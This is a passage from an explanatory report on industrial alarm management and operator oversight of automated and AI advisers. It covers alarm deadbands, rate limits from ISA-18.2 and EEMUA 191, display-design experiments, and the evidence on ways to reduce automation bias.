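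Operators also need time to respond. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, they should be able to carry out a defined response before the situation gets worse. Suppose a tank overflows at a level of 90 per cent and the level can rise by half a percentage point a minute. If the operator needs 20 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and close a valve, the alarm has to sound at 80 per cent or lower. The alarm's priority depends on how bad an overflow would be and how much time there is to prevent it. The usual target is about 5 per cent high-priority alarms, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low.

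Many outputs of anomaly detectors would fail this review. Operators cannot work out what to do from "Unusual combination of readings", because nobody yet knows the cause. Such a message may still be useful, but it should probably appear silently on a separate list. Alford (2019) reports that the committee behind ISA-18.2, the American alarm standard, was preparing separate guidance on alerts, prompts and other notifications.

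### How a deadband stops an alarm repeating

The simulated reactor's pressure alarm goes off at one pressure and clears at a lower one, so that noise does not set it off repeatedly. EEMUA, an association of industrial companies based in Britain, calls this gap a deadband.

Suppose the tank's level readings, taken once a minute from minute 0, are 79.6, 80.3, 79.7, 80.4, 79.6, 80.2, 79.8, 80.6, 79.4, 80.1, 79.3 and 78.7 per cent. The alarm limit is 80 per cent.

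| Setting (illustrative) | Alarms | When they sound |
|---|---|---|
| No deadband (clears below 80%) | 5 | Minutes 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 |
| Deadband of 0.5 points (clears below 79.5%) | 2 | Minutes 1 and 9 |
| Deadband of 1 point (clears below 79%) | 1 | Minute 1 |
| No deadband, but a delay of 2 minutes | 0 | Never, because no high reading lasts 2 minutes |

The wider deadband works because it is larger than the noise. It does not delay the first alarm, but a deadband that is too wide keeps the alarm on long after the level has recovered, so the alarm does not sound again if the level rises a second time. The OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* includes a timer that can raise the alarm again.

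An alarm delay is suitable for filtering out short, harmless spikes. The OPC Foundation gives the example of an electric motor, which briefly draws a large current when it starts. But a delay also leaves the operator less time to respond. With a two-minute delay, the operator of the tank would have 18 minutes to prevent an overflow instead of 20.

### Suppression and shelving

Some alarms matter only in certain states of the plant. Low flow is a problem while a pump is running but not after someone has switched it off, so the system can suppress the alarm then. This works only if the system's record of the equipment is correct. If the screen shows an open valve as closed, suppression could hide the alarm that would have revealed the mistake.

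Operators can also shelve a nuisance alarm themselves. This hides and silences the alarm, so the system should restore it after a set time. A company can forbid shelving for its most important alarms and require each shift to give the next a list of shelved alarms. At Toledo, the operators shelved two high-level alarms 40 minutes before the fire, so a one-hour limit on shelving would not have restored them before it started.

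### Where the rate limits come from

The table gives the main limits for one operator's console, taken from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the 1999 and 2013 editions of the EEMUA 191 guide.

| Measure | ISA-18.2 | EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | About 1, or 2 at most | About 1, or 2 at most |
| Alarms in the worst 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | Under 10 is manageable, over 20 is hard to cope with |
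| Alarms left on for about a day or more | Fewer than 5 | Fewer than 10 |

ISA-18.2 limits alarm floods to less than 1 per cent of the time. EEMUA released the fourth edition of its alarm systems guidance in December 2024, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). ISA has begun a third revision of its standard.

The limit on the average allows the operator about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. The limit for upsets had less behind it at first. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, recount that people questioned it after EEMUA published it in 1999. Five years later, Reising and two other researchers tested it against videos of operators handling upsets on a training simulator. They timed the operators' actions and estimated that each alarm took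 about 49 seconds. Earlier research suggested that people should be busy for no more than 80 per cent of the time, so each alarm needs

49 / 0.8 = 61 seconds

That is almost exactly ten alarms in ten minutes. The calculation supports the limit but can't have been the basis for it. It also assumes that alarms arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, averaging ten every ten minutes, and each takes 49 seconds, an alarm waits nearly two minutes on average before the operator gets to it. At five every ten minutes, the average wait is 17 seconds. Above about 12 every ten minutes, the backlog grows until the flood ends.

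Reising and Montgomery also compared 37 consoles, mostly in North America, with the limits. About a third averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes, and the median console averaged 1.77. But 35 of the 37 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 30 alarms, and 24 of those had one with more than 100. The remaining two consoles never exceeded 20 alarms in ten minutes, though they may not have had a serious upset. The companies acknowledged that their better consoles were overrepresented, so typical consoles were probably worse.

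Average alarm rates can mislead, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. It gives the example of a console with 138 alarms a day, which averages just under one every ten minutes and meets the limit. If 120 of them came in a single hour, the operator would get 20 every ten minutes during that hour.

### Operators at rising alarm rates

Louisiana State University ran two experiments on alarm rates for the Center for Operator Performance, a group of operating companies and automation vendors. The first, reported in Uhack's thesis *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2010), used a pipeline simulator. Students handled 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* Their response times did not differ between the four lower rates but were significantly longer at 20. At the highest rate,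 the students did about 40 per cent better when alarms were grouped by priority instead of listed by time, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. Harvey and colleagues (2015), in an article with the same title as Uhack's thesis, recommend grouping alarms and allowing no more than one a minute.

*Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp, 2011) reports the second experiment, in which 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators worked for an hour at rates of 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. They took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when alarms began to queue. At 26 seconds each, an operator can handle about 23 alarms in ten minutes, so a rate of 30 would leave about seven unhandled every ten minutes and a backlog of about 42 after an hour.

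These times are much shorter than 49 seconds because the operators had nothing else to do. In a real upset they would also be adjusting the plant and talking to field workers. The limit of ten alarms therefore looks about right for someone who also runs the plant, though cautious for someone who only handles alarms.

Grouping alarms by priority helped the professionals less than the students, although 80 per cent of the professionals preferred it. The difference may come from the mix of alarms. A third of the students' alarms were high priority, or nearly seven every ten minutes at the highest alarm rate. Only 5 per cent of the professionals' alarms were high priority, or 1.5 every ten minutes, and so few are easy to find in any list. The Turin–Dublin experiment also found that priorities helped mainly in the hardest scenario.

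Experience made no difference at ten alarms in ten minutes, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast as the students. A manager who watched a new operator on a quiet day could easily overestimate how well they would cope with an upset. The experiments measured how quickly and accurately people handled alarms, so they are weak evidence of whether operators can recognise a false one.

### From 250 alarms to five

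*Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing oversight, because its experiment included a wrong reading. Eleven operators from a Canadian ethylene plant used a detailed simulator of their process. The researchers describe the task in *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (Chemical Processing, 2021). A refrigeration compressor stopped, and the operators had to isolate the plant while it burned off excess gas in the flare. One of the valves they tried to close stayed open, but the screen showed it as closed, and they had to find it.

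The researchers varied the alarms and the automation. The compressor failure set off about 250 alarms in the original design, but about five when the alarms adapted to the state of the plant. A separate program could carry out most of the shutdown, which reduced the operator's actions from about 120 to eight. The researchers measured workload with a questionnaire, and performance by how much gas the plant flared between the first alarm and when the operator identified the fault.

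The automation reduced both workload and flaring. The adaptive alarms clearly reduced workload, but the evidence on flaring is inconsistent. The trade article reports roughly the same amount of flaring with either set of alarms, but concludes that the two techniques reduced response time, workload and flaring by 35 to 70 per cent. The journal article, which covers a third alarm design and six scenarios instead of four, reports that alarm management significantly affected both workload and performance. Its statistical test combined workload and performance, so a large effect on workload could account for much of the result.

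The operators also knew beforehand that a valve would fail, so the experiment measured how fast they found a wrong reading they were looking for, not whether they would have suspected one without being told.

This uncertainty matters for companies that judge an alarm project by the number of alarms it removes. *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (Hydrocarbon Processing, July 2026) described a project at the Petromidia refinery, using Emerson's software, that also brought alarm rates within EEMUA's recommendations. Operators there had routinely faced alarm floods, so the reduction is probably a real improvement, but it does not measure how well they make decisions. Simonson and colleagues removed 98 per cent of the alarms, and it is still unclear whether operators found the stuck valve any sooner.

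Which alarms remain also matters. At Toledo, a project that removed alarms only for being noisy would have started with the one that pointed to the source of the naphtha.

### Showing how the plant works

Most control-room screens show a diagram of the equipment with numbers beside it, and operators have to work out whether the numbers are consistent. An ecological display shows the physical relations between these numbers, such as whether the mass and energy entering a vessel match what leaves it. A simple example is the comparison of flow in with flow out that the CSB recommended after Texas City.

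Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, tested two ecological displays with professional operators on an industrial simulator. The first was based only on an analysis of the plant and its physical constraints. Operators using it finished the trials faster and with fewer control actions than those using the plant's existing screens. The second display also included information about the operators' tasks. It had the same advantages and also led to better diagnoses and higher performance scores. So to improve diagnosis, a display may need to include task information as well as the plant's physical constraints.

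Burns, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested ecological displays with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. The displays improved situation awareness in events that the plant's design and procedures did not cover, but not in events with a procedure to follow.

This is encouraging for the oversight of learned systems, which are also least reliable in conditions outside their training data. But a mass balance depends on accurate flow meters, and if the learned system uses the same meters, a faulty one can make both wrong at once. Neither experiment tested whether operators rejected wrong advice.

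### Overview screens

An overview screen summarises everything one operator is responsible for. Tharanathan, Bullemer and colleagues (2010), in *Functional Versus Schematic Overview Displays*, compared two designs with 18 professional operators from two refineries. The conventional screen showed equipment and numbers. The new one showed the same variables with small gauges marking each variable's normal range and alarm limits, so operators did not have to remember, for example, that 52.3 was too high for a particular flow.

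The operators watched recordings of plant upsets while doing a flag-matching task, which stood in for other control-room work. They called out each change they noticed, and the researchers paused the recording to ask them about the state of the plant.

| Measure | Conventional screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Changes noticed | 11.9% | 28.8% |
| Questions answered correctly | 56.4% | 62.8% |

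The new screen more than doubled the share of changes that operators noticed, with no loss on the other task. Operators using it still missed about 71 per cent of changes. The advantage was smaller in complex upsets, perhaps because so many gauges were moving at once. The screens differed in layout as well as gauges, so the experiment can't separate the two effects, though operators' comments suggested that the gauges mattered more. A research consortium led by Honeywell, which sells control systems, paid for the study.

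The results of an earlier test look more impressive but are harder to interpret. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006) describes how 21 operators at an ethylene site handled simulated upsets. The 11 who used displays based on the same consortium's research took 10.6 minutes on average and succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The ten with traditional displays took 18.1 minutes and succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The first group also detected 48 per cent of events before an alarm, compared with 10 per cent for the second.

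However, the two groups came from different units, and each used the displays it already knew. Differences in training, crews or units could explain part of the gap, even though the researchers matched the scenarios and judged the groups equally skilled.

Fernandes and colleagues note that few studies have tested overview displays on people, and they cite research in nuclear control rooms suggesting that large screens might not improve awareness or diagnosis as designers expected. A display's content seems to matter more than its setup.

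### Why did the controller do that?

Predictive controllers need a display of their own because their moves can be hard to follow. In the earlier example of a reactor that was too hot, the controller calculated that the cooling valve should open by 4 per cent but could open it by only 3. An operator who saw only the 3 per cent move would not know that a limit had set it, or that the controller predicted the reactor would stay too hot for a while.

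Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) found in *The MPC elucidator* that the usual displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not support monitoring, diagnosis or adjustment well. They designed a replacement that showed the controller's behaviour graphically and arranged the information so that operators had to search less.

The paper is a design case study, not a trial, so it gives stronger evidence of what was wrong with the old displays than of how much the new one helped. A similar display could suit a learned controller that forecasts and scores its options, as BCOOLER did. A controller that maps readings directly to valve positions has no forecast to show, so its designers would have to produce one with a separate model, which might not reflect how the controller chose its move.

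### Evidence before the recommendation

An operator who sees a recommendation first may look only for reasons to accept it. A display could instead show the relevant readings, ask the operator to choose an action, and only then reveal the recommendation. This design is meant to reduce commission errors, in which operators follow incorrect recommendations.

The evidence comes from outside process control. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and others in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75 per cent shut down that engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with a traditional checklist. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that automation bias grows when a system recommends specific actions instead of supporting the user's own analysis.

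A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, *To Trust or to Think*, tested the order of information more directly, with 199 people making decisions about meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they were shown the advice and an explanation straight away. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a company that chose a display by operator preference might well reject the safer one.

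How much a delay matters depends on how quickly the fault develops. Speed was the adviser's clearest benefit in the Turin–Dublin experiment, and delaying its advice by a minute would probably lose some of that benefit. A pause makes more sense for a setpoint change that can wait.

The advice also has to fit with the operator's other guidance. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several participants in that experiment didn't notice the adviser's suggestions at first, and many preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the adviser only when they were short of time, which is when they were least able to check it. When the advice and the procedures seemed to conflict, participants stopped using the adviser because the screen was confusing, though in a log this might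 look like independent judgment.

### Confidence and the limits of the training data

A system could also display its confidence in each output and whether current conditions resemble its training data, so that the operator could concentrate on the doubtful cases. Jovchevski and colleagues, again citing Parasuraman and Manzey, list a lack of feedback on confidence in each output as a cause of automation bias. This supports the idea but does not show that a particular confidence display would improve decisions in a control room.

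People who have to check many AI outputs seem to want this kind of help. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), four groups of three experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look where they knew the AI was weak. The workshops collected needs and ideas but did not measure whether the resulting designs helped people catch more errors.

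Reading a confidence score takes a second or two, but the checks it prompts take much longer. In the earlier example, 30 of the 600 recommendations made each month are wrong. If the system marks 60 as doubtful, including 18 of the wrong ones, checking those 60 at five minutes each takes five hours, compared with 50 hours for all 600.

But the other 12 of the 30 errors have high confidence scores. If an operator who used to catch 24 errors now checks only the low-confidence recommendations, they can catch at most 18, and the catch rate falls from 80 per cent to at most 60 per cent. A company should therefore measure how many errors its system makes with high confidence, and have operators check some of the high-confidence recommendations too. Confidence scores also don't reveal a drifting sensor whose readings still look normal.

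### An independent reading

The system could require operators to enter a reading from an instrument it does not use before they accept important advice. This is meant to guard against models that rely on a faulty sensor and operators who open the evidence without taking it in. The argument for this design is based on accidents and the Berlin experiments, not on a trial of the design itself.

Checking a reading that is already on another screen might take 30 seconds, which adds up to ten minutes a day for 20 recommendations. If a field worker has to read a gauge, each check might take 15 minutes, or five hours a day for the same number. A company would therefore have to reserve field readings for decisions that could cause serious harm and that can wait.

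Software can make some of these comparisons, as Toledo's new level-meter alarm does, even when the operator is too busy to make them. The operator's check is more useful when the second source is outside the control system, such as a worker who can smell oil.

### Rehearsing with planted faults

Operators can also practise with a simulator that sometimes gives wrong advice or fails to raise an alarm. The evidence for this is stronger than for the other three designs because the Berlin group tested it on a task that resembles process control. Practice with wrong advice improved only the checking of advice, and practice with missed alarms improved only the checking for missed alarms, so the sessions need to include both kinds of failure.

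The sessions take operators away from the console, but they can also measure oversight. If 30 operators each faced one planted error every three months, the company would have 120 results a year. If they caught 96 of the errors, the true catch rate would probably be between 72 and 86 per cent. The sessions would also need plenty of correct advice, or operators could score well by rejecting everything. Operators also shouldn't know that a day's session contains a fault, because they would then be looking for it, like those who were looking for the stuck valve.

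### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Explanations can make operators worse at judging an AI's advice. In a 2021 study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

On the two-rate test, that is a change in willingness to reject advice, not in the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Suppose an operator rejects 80 per cent of wrong advice and 10 per cent of right advice, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. If explanations made the operator more accepting without improving discrimination, the rates might fall to 60 and 3 per cent, with d′ still about 2.1. The operator would reject less right advice and report more trust in the system, but would accept twice as much wrong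 advice, 40 per cent instead of 20.

The tasks with reviews and exam questions were very different from control-room work, where an operator may be able to test an explanation against the plant. But at Marshall, the analyst's references to column separation made a wrong conclusion more convincing. A detector that lists the sensors behind an alarm could mislead operators in the same way, since one such method named none of the faulty sensors in 10 of 24 attacks.

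An explanation is more useful if it gives the operator something to check. An operator can test the explanation "The feed meter reads 5 per cent high, so the outlet flow should exceed the inlet flow on the backup meter", but can do little to test "The feed meter contributed most to this alarm". Jovchevski and colleagues propose two related tools: "reflection machines", which prompt users to reconsider a decision, and "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the system's output. They argue for these tools on philosophical grounds and do not test them in a control room.

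### How strong the evidence is

| Design | Error it targets | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deadbands and delays | Missing an alarm among repeats | Strong for fewer alarms, weak for better decisions |
| About 10 alarms in 10 minutes at most | Late or missed responses | Moderate: students, 25 professionals and timed simulator videos |
| Grouping alarms by priority | Answering minor alarms first | Moderate for students at high rates, weaker for professionals |
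| Alarms that adapt to the plant's state | Overlooking a fault in a flood | Good for lower workload, inconsistent for performance (11 operators) |
| Ecological displays | Wrong diagnosis, especially of unfamiliar faults | Moderate: professionals on petrochemical and nuclear simulators |
| Gauges on overview screens | Omission errors | Moderate: 18 professionals, who still missed most changes |
| Graphic display for predictive control | Misreading the controller's moves | Weak: a design case study |
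| Evidence before the recommendation | Commission errors | Moderate in other fields, indirect for process control |
| Confidence and training limits | Commission errors | Weak: indirect, and may reduce checking of confident errors |
| Independent reading | Commission errors from bad sensors or careless checks | Weak: inferred from accidents and student experiments |
| Planted faults in training | Omission or commission errors, depending on the fault | Moderate: students on a simulated life-support system |
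| Explanations | Commission errors | Mixed: can increase acceptance of wrong advice |
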